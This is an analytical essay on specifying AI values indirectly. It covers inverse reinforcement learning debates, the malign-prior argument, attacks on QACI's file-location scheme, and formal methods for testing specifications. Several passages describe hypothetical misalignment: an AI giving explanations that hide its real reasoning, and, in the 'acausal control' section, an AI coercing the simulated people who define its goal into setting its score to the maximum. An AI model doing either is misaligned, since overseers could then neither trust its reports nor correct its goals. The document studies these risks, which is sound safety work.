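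The comparison with physics has a weakness, which Armstrong and Mindermann's later result makes clear. Induction favours theories that predict observations well, but a theory of someone's values and biases makes exactly the same predictions if both are reversed. Another test has to separate them. Kosoy hoped to ask which utility function a person pursues most intelligently. This excludes someone who always picks the worst option, but a utility function that rewards a person for doing whatever they do makes anyone look perfectly intelligent. Kosoy acknowledged that many details were missing, including which utility functions should count as more likely from the start. (Kosoy also agreed that testing would be very hard, but suggested trying a finished goal on simple scenarios.)

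Christiano was willing to assume that an AI could make powerful inferences, but did not think anyone had stated clearly what it should infer. People may consist of several processes that want different things, change their preferences over time, or want different things depending on the available options. They may also have conflicting preferences about their preferences, and the preferences they reach after reflection could depend on the course that reflection takes.

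Kosoy replied that a utility function could be a good guide to what people should do even if it described their behaviour poorly. When people notice a bias in their own decisions, they usually think they have been stupid, not that they don't know what they want. Calling the choice a mistake only makes sense if they were trying to achieve something.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a hierarchical structure, which a utility function loses by reducing everything to one scale. It also argues that IRL recovers people's preferences between outcomes but not the rewards that produced those preferences. An AI might learn that someone wants a promotion without learning why.

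To make the disagreement more concrete, Christiano asked what Kosoy's method would infer from the decisions of a committee. Suppose two members score four options as follows:

| Option | First member | Second member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A committee that chooses Y acts as if it were maximising the total of its members' utilities. Kosoy showed that a rational, cooperative committee always acts as if it were maximising some weighted sum of those utilities, so an AI could look for that sum. But a real committee might argue for hours and settle for W, which is worse for both members than Y and so doesn't maximise any weighted sum. Christiano said an AI could discover that the members should have chosen Y only by working out what they would agree on after further discussion. In that case, the AI might as well define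 the goal by that discussion.

Kosoy thought proper inference would recover the results of long deliberation by itself. In Kosoy's example, a patient usually takes a homeopathic pill but follows the evidence from clinical trials when there is time to think. An AI that attributes the usual choice to a lack of thinking time could infer that the patient wants whichever pill works. Christiano would instead have let the patient think and then used the answer.

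Kosoy and Christiano were closer than they first appeared, and Kosoy came to see hypothetical deliberation about actions as a possible approach. Both methods need an account of what makes reflection go well. Kosoy would put it into a theory of rational agents, while Christiano would choose the people and their circumstances and let them work it out. Christiano's method needs fewer assumptions about the structure of people's values, but it gives a definite answer even if people's reflection depends on accidents, such as which argument they hear first.

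### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that optimising any formal statement of values cannot by itself keep an AI reliably aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. The argument combines three premises:

- Facts about what people choose never imply what anyone ought to choose, as David Hume argued.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no utility function can represent them completely.
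- A powerful AI changes the world in ways that make the concepts in its specification obsolete. For example, an AI designed to be transparent may learn to give clear explanations that don't reflect its real reasoning, a distinction its designers had not needed to make.

Spizzirri says the usual remedy for each problem depends on solving another. Learning values from data works only if the data support a single answer, and they don't when values are plural. Weighing plural values requires a reason to prefer some weights over others, which the data can't provide. Either solution becomes outdated when the concepts change.

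The paper applies this to IRL and three other ways of training AI systems, but it does not discuss indirect normativity. Hume's premise affects an indirect definition less than it affects IRL. Christiano's definition uses data to describe a person's brain, which is a factual matter. It assumes that the AI should follow that person's eventual conclusions, and doesn't try to derive this from the data. Spizzirri would answer that an assumption only moves the gap between facts and values elsewhere. That is true, so no proof or experiment can show that the assumption is right. But it may still be correct, so the premise doesn't make the definition ill-posed.

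Spizzirri also asks how anyone would know that a specification matched the objective moral facts, if such facts exist. An indirect definition has the same problem. The people in the deliberation might discover such facts, but nobody outside it could confirm this before the AI began to act.

If values are plural, the difficulty is greatest for MetaEthical.AI, which has to combine many utility functions into one ranking. Ku's use of higher-order preferences doesn't avoid it, since preferences about how to resolve conflicts can also conflict, as Spizzirri argues. The difficulty is smaller for Christiano's definition and QACI. Their deliberators have to produce scores, but they can consider each conflict separately and don't need a general rule for trading liberty against equality. Even the wisest person has to make such choices in order to act, so losing something valuable doesn't show that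 the choice was bad. The more serious problem is that two equally sensible people might reflect for a million years and reach different conclusions. A formula that names one of them would still give a definite answer, but that answer would depend on which person it named.

The third premise counts strongly against a fixed list of values, but less against a deliberation that can examine new situations. In Christiano's 2012 definition, the people deliberating can simulate what the AI is about to do and notice that "transparency" has come to mean two different things. Spizzirri objects that regular updates leave an AI pursuing a target that its own actions keep changing, but these people could consider an action's effects before the AI takes it. The fixed parts of the definition, such as the description of the person and the opening question, can't adapt like this. The AI's estimates may also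 fail in situations unlike any it has learned from, even if the deliberators would have understood those situations perfectly.

The three premises do not show that an indirect definition is impossible. The deliberators can consider evidence, conflicts and new concepts together, so they don't need to finish solving one problem before starting another. But the definition's success then depends on whether they would reason well.

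Spizzirri prefers AI systems that develop values through interaction, with people specifying the conditions instead of the values. Indirect normativity also specifies a process and leaves the values to emerge from it. Spizzirri concedes that verifying emergent values is at least as hard as verifying specified ones, but thinks the risks are manageable because researchers can observe the process and correct it. In indirect normativity, the deliberation is hypothetical, so researchers cannot observe or correct it.

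## Errors that other agents could introduce on purpose

The errors described so far are accidental, with causes such as noise, missing evidence or a wrong theory of people. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano described how errors could also be deliberate. An AI that considers every possible explanation of its evidence will consider some that contain intelligent beings, and those beings may have reasons to mislead it.

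### A prior over every program

The argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation. Before any evidence, the probability of a string of data x is

P(x) = sum of 2^(−length in bits) over all programs that print x

A program that is ten bits shorter than another has 2^10 = 1,024 times as much weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years can outweigh a longer one that finishes in a second.

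The prior is attractive because it requires no knowledge of what it has to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the prior's predictions become accurate after enough observations if the data come from any computable process. Value specifications use similar priors. Christiano's 2012 definition selects the simplest program that matches a brain recording, and QACI gives more weight to simple universes and simple ways of finding a file.

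### How agents could exploit it

Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), sets out Christiano's argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room, and another might simulate our whole universe and pick out the typing. A third might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The argument that this third kind could control the prediction has six steps:

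1. Some very short programs produce universes with intelligent life. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could be enough for the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, including a suitable starting pattern and an instruction about which cell to read as output.
2. Some civilisations in these universes discover that their physics is simple, and realise that their actions therefore affect the prior.
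3. Some of them want to influence other universes, and can do so if someone there uses the prior to make an important decision.
4. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would probably read, and take control of those parts.
5. They predict the decision-maker's observations correctly until the important moment, and then give a prediction that serves their own aims.
6. Their program is short compared with honest programs that have predicted equally well, so it has a large share of the weight when they do this.

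Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and later switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because its inhabitants think of the switch themselves, so it doesn't have to be in the program.

Step 6 is harder to defend. An honest program has to describe our universe and then identify one keyboard in it, which takes many bits. The simulators can save some of those bits by concentrating on places where someone is using the prior for an important decision. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits a given civilisation, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all other cases would multiply the simulators' weight in the remaining ones by 10^9 to 10^12. This is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits, but nobody knows whether that is enough to outweigh the honest program.

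*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a version by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, that relies less on such guesses. Suppose another universe has the same physics as ours but a different starting state, and a civilisation there builds a trillion copies of our planet. A program for the real planet or for any one copy has to specify the physics, its universe's starting state and the planet's location. If these programs are all about equally long, the real planet has only about a trillionth of the total weight.

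The copies of Earth could also be physical, so an AI could not avoid the problem by ignoring simulated worlds. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), Taylor imagines aliens using spare galaxies to build "zoo" planets that resemble Earth, and interfering with them using tiny machines.

### The dispute over the argument

A commenter under Wyeth's post defended the prior by arguing that its total error, measured in bits, can exceed an honest program's by at most about the length of that program. But a 1,000-bit honest program would allow about 100 occasions on which the prior gives the truth a probability of only one in 1,000, since each adds about 10 bits of error. Another commenter replied that a program with its own goals could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction. In everyday forecasting, a wrong prediction would soon discredit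 the program, but an AI that uses the prior once, to decide the whole future, might never get the chance to learn from its mistake.

Michael Cohen doubted step 4. The inhabitants of a program can't observe which parts of their universe become its output, so Cohen thought their guesses could be no better than chance. In one of Cohen's examples, a small machine has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, which makes 3^80, or about 10^38, combinations. Christiano answered in the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021) that most of these combinations produce nothing useful and that the inhabitants could influence many of the others at once, perhaps by building enormous structures or producing events with unusually high energies. A program that reads such a structure or event could well be simpler than the honest explanation, which has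 to read one particular camera on Earth.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people using a practical approximation, but such an approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is slow. One reader replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation, just as an expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess what will impress it without building a copy of it. Another commenter, under nostalgebraist's post, largely accepted the objection and said the answer depends on how someone gets access to an uncomputable prior and which approximation they use.

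Other researchers think the argument does not depend on this particular prior. Matolcsi takes this view in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, argued that the danger applies to any AI that prefers simple explanations, looks for explanations of its own observations in particular, and can reason well about what other civilisations would do. If such an AI is the most important decision-maker on its planet, it might notice that simulators would have more reason to copy its experience than a passer-by's, which gives it more reason to suspect that it is in a simulation.

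Wyeth was sceptical at first but came to think the argument had no obvious logical flaw. The argument still requires another universe that is simple, produces life fairly quickly, has a lot of computing power, and contains beings who care about influencing universes they will never visit. Wyeth guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists no later post.

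That guess is less reassuring for a value specification. Nobody can run the Solomonoff prior in practice, but a formula can refer to a similar prior exactly, and the AI will then try to estimate what the formula specifies. Xu discusses the extreme case of using the prior to construct a utility function for the entire future. Few decisions would be more worth influencing, so Xu expects the resulting utility function to represent the values of some simulated universe.

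### False locations in QACI

QACI has to find its question, answer and observation files among all the universes that its abstract quantum computer could produce. A civilisation that simulates our planet copies these files too. If the formula finds the copies, the answer it uses will come from a person the simulators can manipulate. The mistake would be in U itself, so estimating U more accurately would not help.

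Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* includes several defences. The simplest is to make the observation files long and distinctive, for example by including an explanation of QACI, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. A random file of n bits has only a 2^(−n) probability of appearing in a given place by chance, so long files protect well against coincidences, but not against simulators, who can obtain the files by running a copy of our history. Leake and Persson also considered tying the locations to the AI's code as it runs, but were unsure whether this would help. A complete copy of our world would include the running code.

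The signature protects the answer file. Without it, the program that extracts files could take any random patch of matter and decode it as an answer. The signature is 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes, and Leake and Persson want the function that produces it to meet three requirements:

- The AI must be unable to compute it by any trick, though people can. For example, it might need a quantum computer while the AI has only ordinary ones.
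- Computing it must take longer than the correct extraction programs could afford.
- It must be hard to find two inputs with the same signature.

To show that this works, someone would have to prove that no shortcut exists, even for a superintelligence. Cryptographers usually have weaker evidence, such as years of failed attempts to break a function. Even a perfect signature would prove only that somebody had done the calculation, so simulators with a suitable computer could sign a false answer as easily as people could sign a real one.

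QACI's location function, Loc, keeps only the world-states with the most weight, to stop attackers from making it select a later copy of a file instead of the original. But the formula applies this rule separately to each universe, each pair of extraction programs and each exact file, so it never compares our question file with a copy in another universe. It also never compares a false answer with the real one, because their text differs.

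A false answer has less weight the later it appears. In Leake and Persson's sketch of physics, weight falls roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a false answer that takes 100 times as long to appear as the real one has about 1/10,000 of the real one's weight, other things being equal. The defence works only if the real answer outweighs all the false ones combined.

The remaining defences are penalties for complexity and running time. The running-time penalty in Loc applies to the programs that extract and replace files, not to the universe that contains them. The physics sketch penalises universes separately. It treats a universe's starting data as a binary number N and gives it a weight proportional to 1 ÷ (N + 1)², so each bit removed from the data multiplies the weight by about four. A universe with starting data ten bits shorter than ours would have about a million times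 as much weight, enough to offset taking 1,000 times as many steps to reach the files. Showing that the penalties work would require knowing how briefly our universe and universes with interfering civilisations can each be described.

False locations don't need to have nearly all the weight to change what the AI does. Suppose the simulators give a score of 1 to an action that benefits them and 0 to everything else, while the real person gives that action 0 and the best alternative 0.9. If w is the simulators' share of the weight, the AI prefers their action when

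w × 1 > (1 − w) × 0.9

which is true once w exceeds about 47%.

Leake and Persson wondered whether a goal that scores whole worlds would be safer than one that scores actions, because an AI might then disregard "hijacked sims" in which it can't affect much of the future. They weren't sure it would help. Taylor considered a similar remedy, giving more weight to places whose decisions affect more of the universe, but was pessimistic because designers would have to know beforehand which parts of the universe matter. Aliens could exploit any mistake by giving their zoo planets control of a region that only seems important.

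Xu suggests using very precise historical data to determine which version of the prior to use, so that outsiders can't predict it and prepare for it. QACI's designers could try this, since they haven't settled on a measure of simplicity. But Xu's suggestion assumes that reproducing the history would take the simulators too much computation, and in Dai's version of the argument they reproduce it anyway.

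A commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that if aliens can corrupt an AI's predictions about a person, they can also corrupt the utility function it infers from that person's behaviour. They proposed relying only on periods for which the honest and malicious explanations predict the same behaviour. An AI might learn some of the person's short-term goals this way, but a verdict reached after a million years of deliberation falls well outside those periods.

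### An AI that influences its own goal

Dai had earlier raised a separate objection to Christiano's 2012 definition that does not involve other universes. Dai worried that the AI might get the hypothetical person to output something easy to maximise, and thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

The AI could do this only through the people's simulations of it. For example, the AI might adopt a policy of cooperating only if they set the number to its maximum regardless of the AI's other actions. If they discovered this policy and gave in, the AI would have influenced its own goal without sending them anything. Dai called this "acausal control".

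One participant in the discussion answered that the AI has no such control if the people inside never run it, and that they should keep it out of their calculation as they would any other dangerous program. Christiano replied that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because their control over it depends on responding to what it does. The participant then distinguished the final number, which the AI is supposed to influence, from the people who decide how to calculate it, whom the AI should not be able to influence.

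Dai questioned whether that boundary would hold, because if the people write a formula that refers to the AI, they have let the AI in, whether or not they evaluate the formula themselves. Dai thought Christiano expected them to blur the boundary deliberately once they understood how to do so safely, perhaps to make the AI rewrite itself into a safer one. Christiano accepted this interpretation.

The exchange clarified Christiano's plan but didn't show that it was safe. The people would have to learn how to resist the AI's influence before simulating it, and the definition doesn't ensure that they would. They might also run the AI by accident, for instance while searching through all programs up to a certain length.

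### Why these errors are hard to find beforehand

QACI's formula includes an instruction to locate the question file in a universe that contains it. The instruction seems correct to a reader, but whether it leads to our file or a copy depends on sums over programs and universes that nobody can calculate.

The risk of deliberate errors also depends on the language in which the prior measures program length. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write most programs is then to use one such command to run a block of ordinary Python. If the imaginary language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, almost every short program would bypass them. Nobody would notice this by reading a description of what the programs were supposed to do.

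Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that two usual defences of the Solomonoff prior are in tension, because computable approximations to the prior do not always converge. The first defence is that versions of the prior based on different programming languages come to agree as data accumulate, and the second is that people can use computable approximations. A specification that behaves well under one approximation could therefore fail under the prior that the AI uses.

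Small tests won't reveal the problem either, because a toy world of a few bits can't contain a civilisation. Larger tests, on questions whose answers developers already know, would also miss it. Simulators who wanted to keep their influence would answer all of those questions correctly, since a wrong answer would count against their program.

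## Proving what a specification implies

People can prove things about a formula that nobody can evaluate. For example, they can prove what the last digit of 7^(10^100) is without computing the whole number. Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about how well such proofs substitute for running a specification.

### The dispute over executable specifications

Hayes and Jones argued in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989) that a specification should describe the properties a system must have, in whatever notation describes them best. Requiring a specification to be executable limits what its writers can express. A proof can also cover every case, rather than one case per run.

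One of their examples was the Hamming numbers, whole numbers with no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. One line of logic defines the sequence, but no program can finish listing it because it never ends. Their case is strongest for problems that the same notation can express but no program can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) gives a newer example, specifying a program that prints whether the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) is true. Either a program that just prints "true" or one that just prints "false" must be correct, and a writer can state the requirement without knowing which.

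A later theorem also supports Hayes and Jones. To prove something about a loop, people usually look for an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round. In *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, Blass and Gurevich describe a loop with three variables for which every invariant strong enough to prove the loop correct is undecidable, meaning that no program can always tell whether it holds. The loop therefore could not be proved correct if only checkable statements were allowed.

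Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied that incorrect software was a more serious problem than limited notation, so developers should use every available means of validation. Fuchs rewrote Hayes and Jones's examples in a logic language, in which the programmer writes conditions and the computer searches for something that satisfies them. Fuchs added an upper limit to the Hamming numbers example, and with a limit of 20 the result was 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 16, 18 and 20. The original formula also admits 1, which has no prime factors, so the translation had changed the specification slightly, but the discrepancy is easy to notice in the printed list.

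Fuchs's best example is a specification for editing a text file. An edit consists of line numbers to delete and new lines to add. Suppose a file has two identical lines and the edited version has one. The expected edits delete either the first line or the second. The specification also allows three others, each of which deletes both lines and then adds one back in a different place. A search for solutions finds cases like these, which the specification's writer may never have considered.

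Gravell and Henderson (1996), in *Executing formal specifications need not be harmful*, reviewed the arguments for and against executing specifications, and ran the published specification of a commercial software package to validate it. They concluded that execution can be a very valuable supplement to inspection and proof. *Agile specifications* (2009) suggested that advances in tools might make it possible to run some of the specifications that Hayes and Jones had thought infeasible to execute.

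Fuchs's trick of adding a limit works less well for a value specification. Raising the limit from 20 to 1,000 doesn't change the Hamming numbers up to 20, so a short run gives part of the real answer. But a week of deliberation doesn't give part of the verdict people would reach after a million years, because they might later reverse everything they concluded in that week. Fuchs listed inspection, reasoning and execution as the ways to validate a specification, so only inspection and reasoning remain for one that can't be executed.

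### Contradictions and empty requirements

People checking a specification should first establish by reasoning that it does not contradict itself, because any theorem can be proved from a contradiction, including the ones they hoped to prove. *Analyzing specifications*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a specification as inconsistent if someone can prove a theorem both true and false from it.

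Hayes and Jones's definition of a square root, as Fuchs quotes it, has this problem if read literally. For x ≥ 0, it says that

√x = r₁ exactly when some real number r satisfies r² = x and |r₁ − r| < 0.01

Both 2 and 2.005 are within 0.01 of a real square root of 4. The definition therefore makes √4 equal to both, which implies 2 = 2.005. Hayes and Jones evidently meant that either number would be an acceptable answer, and saying so removes the contradiction. But −2 is then also acceptable, because its square is 4. A reader can find both faults without calculating a square root.

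Fuchs complained that nobody could use this definition to test a proposed answer, since it refers to an exact real number without saying how to find it. But a little reasoning is enough to test one. To test 1.41 as an answer for x = 2, we can square 1.40 and 1.42, which gives 1.96 and 2.0164. Since 2 lies between these squares, its square root lies between 1.40 and 1.42, so 1.41 is acceptable.

A consistent specification can still require nothing. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* explains that a specification corresponds to a set of possible implementations, while code is one member of that set. If the set is empty, no program can meet the specification. If it contains every program, the specification is vacuous, and proving that a program satisfies it is worthless. A utility function that gives every action the same score is vacuous because every action maximises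 it.

Two examples, one that the specification accepts and one that it rejects, are enough to show that it neither accepts everything nor rejects everything. Daniel Jackson and colleagues built tools that search for such examples automatically. According to the lecture slides, these tools either show the user a specific problem or find none, which doesn't prove that there is none.

### Consequences that the writer expects

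The next check is whether the specification implies things its writer takes for granted. Kemmerer (1985), in *Testing Formal Specifications to Detect Design Errors*, calls an expected requirement valid if every implementation of the specification meets it, satisfiable if at least one does, and unsatisfiable if none does.

In Kemmerer's example of a university library, the critical requirements include that no book is both on loan and available, and that nobody borrows more than a fixed number of books. A library that never lends anything would meet all the requirements, so people need to check separately that the system can do its job.

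One expected requirement is that a search for titles by an author called Clyde Wroteit returns two, because the library owns two of his three published books. Nobody can run the specification, but people can execute it symbolically by following its rules with letters in place of books. The rule for this search collects the title of every book by the author without requiring that the library own it, so the search returns three titles, even though the specification satisfies all the critical requirements.

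Symbolic execution can cover infinitely many cases at once. In another of Kemmerer's examples, a borrower two books below the limit L tries to borrow three more. The number on loan goes from L − 2 to L − 1 and then L, and the rules don't allow the third loan. After returning the first book, the borrower has L − 1 on loan and can borrow the third. This reasoning works for every limit of at least two.

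### Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one

Suppose a specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order. It is consistent, and it isn't vacuous because it rejects [2, 1]. For the input [3, 1, 2], it accepts the right answer, [1, 2, 3], but it also accepts [4, 5, 6] because the writer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

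Checking a right answer and then a wrong one in this way is a symbolic test. It works even if nobody can run the specification, as long as someone can prove whether the specification accepts each answer. Further tests can show whether a repair is adequate. If the writer adds that the output must have the same length and contain the same values as the input, the specification rejects 4, 5, 6. But for the input 2, 1, 1, it still accepts 1, 2, 2. The output has to contain each number as many times as the input does, and Fuchs's version of the specification requires this by calling the output a permutation.

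*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) automates symbolic tests of specifications written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. For each problem, the tool takes three inputs with known right answers and uses the prover to try to show that the specification accepts those answers. It then changes each answer in up to five ways, such as by dropping a number from a list, and records the fraction of altered answers for which the proof fails. A specification that accepts everything would pass the first part and score 0 on the second.

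One problem was to find the numbers that two lists share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4 had written a specification requiring every number in the output to be in both lists, with no repetitions, and human reviewers had labelled it strong. The tool found that the specification also accepts 4 alone or 5 alone, because it does not require every shared number to appear, and gave it a score of 0.6. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that even an empty list satisfies it.

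The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the human labels, but at least three specifications labelled strong were too weak. One was supposed to define the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but only required the output to be at least that large. For a list containing 2 and 9, it would accept 100. In a few other cases, a good specification rejected a supposedly correct answer that turned out to be wrong. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

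A failed proof is weaker evidence than a proof of the opposite, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely here, since the tool tries wrong answers only after the prover has accepted the right ones, and the two proofs should be almost identical. But some proofs about particular values are hard. To show that 97 is prime, the prover may have to check every smaller number as a possible divisor, which takes about as much work as running a program that does the same check.

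### A larger test of written specifications

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked AI systems to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The specifications were for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs in the language Rust. Each had to describe both the valid inputs and the correct outputs, and the researchers tested it with four kinds of example:

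| Example | Correct verdict | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept | 80 |
| Invalid input | Reject | 21 |
| Correct output | Accept | 78 |
| Incorrect output | Reject | 55 |

Many examples came from competitors who had tried to break one another's programs with unusual inputs. The evaluator first tried to prove that the specification accepted an example, and also that it rejected the example. If neither proof succeeded, the evaluator translated the specification into an ordinary program and ran it.

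Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models in the study, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%. It would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only examples that a specification should accept, which means that many of its specifications were too permissive. Yet it wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly.

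In one problem, a program had to divide a range of numbers into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that at least one number in each pair be odd. For the range 3 to 6, it accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. A program that produced these pairs could have passed verification.

The researchers estimated that a few dozen examples of each kind would have caught most of the faulty specifications, but the estimate covers only faults that the full set of examples revealed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of tests can rule out every error.

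The evaluator also relied heavily on running the specifications. For the two best models, it settled more of the output tests by execution than by proof alone. A value specification cannot be run, so a test that nobody can settle by proof remains unsettled.

### Kosoy's scenario test

Kosoy suggested a similar test for values in the 2016 discussion of goal inference. People would describe some scenarios in exact mathematics. They would then ask a superintelligent mathematical oracle, an AI that only answers questions about mathematics, to compare the scenarios' values under the utility function being checked.

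For example, scenario A might be a world in which nobody survives, and scenario B a world in which ten thousand people live long lives that they would gladly live again. The expected theorem is U(B) > U(A). If the oracle supplied a proof, a proof assistant could check every step, so people would not have to trust the oracle. A proof that U(A) > U(B) would reveal a serious mistake in the definition. If the oracle found no proof either way, people would learn little, because U(B) > U(A) might be true but too hard to prove.

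This test would check U itself, so it could reveal errors in the definition separately from errors in the AI's estimate of U. It would be hardest to apply to indirect normativity, because claims about the outcome of a very long deliberation probably have no short proofs.

Kosoy acknowledged that the test would work only for sufficiently simple scenarios, which leaves a lot of room for perverse instantiation, an outcome that satisfies the goal as written but that its writers would hate. A scenario simple enough to write out might include how many people there are and how happy they are, but not whether someone has drugged them. An optimiser will consider futures in which such details matter.

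Kosoy nevertheless thought that passing simple tests would be much stronger evidence for a definition that people had principled reasons to believe correct than for a heuristic AI. A probability calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of being right before the test, and would certainly pass if it were. A mistake in the principled definition, such as a reversed sign, would usually affect simple cases too, so perhaps a wrong version would pass only 10% of the time. The heuristic system has learned from cases like those in the test, so a wrong version might pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the chances of being right are

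0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91% for the principled definition

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53% for the heuristic system

The argument depends on which mistakes the definition is likely to contain. Simple scenarios should expose a reversed sign but would not expose a wrong account of how people's values develop over a million years. If the likely mistakes are mostly of the second kind, a wrong principled definition will pass almost as often as a wrong heuristic one.

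Kosoy also considered asking an AI questions in ordinary terms about the utility function, which would allow more complicated scenarios. People would first need to define manipulation formally, so that they could require answers that don't manipulate them. Kosoy had only rudimentary ideas about how to define it.

### Theorems to prove about QACI

Some useful theorems about QACI don't require predicting a person's answer. The most basic is that every action has a score. QACI rescales the answers within each hypothesis about where the files are. If it does this by dividing by the total weight of the valid answers, a hypothesis with no valid answers would lead to division by zero, so the definition would need a rule for that case.

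Another is that the score does not rate all actions equally:

there are actions a and b for which Score(a) ≠ Score(b)

The specification could give every action the same score even if every answer is a sensible scoring function. Suppose that half the weight belongs to a function u and the other half to its opposite, 1 − u. An action that u scores at 0.9 gets 0.1 from 1 − u, for an average of 0.5. Every other action also averages 0.5, so the AI would have no reason to prefer any of them. A theorem that at least two actions score differently would rule this out, but it would be weak reassurance. It would still hold if the two actions scored 0.5 and 0.5000001, or if the scores came entirely from simulators in another universe.

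The physics sketch should also imply that if its formula counts one state of the world as being in the future of another, the first state can develop from the second. The published version fails this requirement because it can mix up a universe's branches, and anyone who tried to prove the implication would probably have discovered the mistake. AI systems could attempt many such proofs, and people could also try to prove that QACI agrees with a second, separately written specification.

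Loc, the function that finds files, can be tested symbolically on the toy world 11010, where the file is 01, in the third and fourth places. Loc correctly accepts a pair of programs that reads and replaces those two bits. It should reject a pair that reads the first two bits, 11, and flips the first to get 01. But the two equations that define a valid pair also accept this one, as long as the program that writes a new file flips the file's first bit too. Only the simplicity term penalises the wrong location. The penalty is small for a two-bit file, but for a long file the programs would usually have to store a correction nearly as long as the file. QACI's safety against false locations of this kind therefore depends on the length of its files and on its measure of simplicity, which is still unsettled.

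Designers could also prove conditional theorems, which state what would follow if some assumption about the world were true. Suppose that the real person's answer scores action a at 0.9 and action b at 0.2, and that this answer has a share w of the total weight. All other answers lie between 0 and 1, so at worst they favour b by a full point. Therefore

Score(a) − Score(b) ≥ 0.7w − (1 − w)

The right side is positive when *w* is greater than 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 59%. Above that share, *a* will score higher than *b* whatever the other answers are, including any that simulators supply. Nobody can calculate *w*, so the designers would still have to argue that the real answer has more than about 59% of the weight.

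## Comparing a specification with a second one

To prove something about a specification, people first have to think of a property it should have, and they may never think of the one that matters. A second specification reduces the need to think of such properties. Two teams independently write the same intention down as mathematics, and anyone can then look for a case where the two specifications disagree.

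For example, a second team working only from the verbal explanation of QACI's physics would probably have defined the future of a state correctly, and comparing its definition with the published formula would have exposed the mistake in the formula.

A disagreement between the two specifications shows that at least one is wrong or that the intention was ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have made the same mistake. Suppose each team gets 10% of the definitions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of the definitions, and seldom in the same way. But if eight of those ten percentage points come from an ambiguity in the instructions that misleads both teams in the same way, fixing every disagreement would still leave about 8% of the definitions wrong.

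A comparison can't check an assumption that both specifications share, such as that an AI should follow the conclusions of an ideal deliberation. Ku's tests of MetaEthical.AI have the same limitation.

### Proofs that two specifications agree

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, tested whether AI systems could write a specification and prove it equivalent to one that a person had written. They wrote specifications for 161 small programming problems in the proof assistant Lean. For each problem, an AI system read an English description, wrote its own specification, and then had to prove that exactly the same programs satisfied both specifications.

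The researchers deliberately wrote their specifications in a form that Lean could not evaluate, so that a system could not copy them and use the copy as a program. For example, one problem was to add two numbers, x and y. The human specification required that

result − x − y = 0

while an AI system's version required the result to equal x + y. A proof of equivalence has to show that each requirement implies the other, which is easy here. It was much harder for most of the other problems. With ten minutes per problem, between 71% and 87% of the systems' specifications were valid Lean, but the best system proved only three of the 161 equivalent to the human version.

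*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divides equivalence with a reference specification into soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if every program it accepts is correct according to the reference, and complete if it accepts every correct program. In one of the paper's 189 problems, a program removes the item at position k from a list, counting from 0. A five-item list has positions 0 to 4, so the program should accept any k below 5. A specification that allows only k below 4 wrongly excludes the last item, and one that allows k below 6 includes a position that doesn't exist.

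AI provers established both soundness and completeness for fewer than 4% of the specifications that two models had written. Tests on particular inputs and outputs accepted 51.0% of one model's specifications and 41.6% of the other's. Ye and colleagues then read 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests but had no proof, and found that the tests were right every time. The theorems were true, but the provers had failed to prove them. (Twenty cases are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 14%.)

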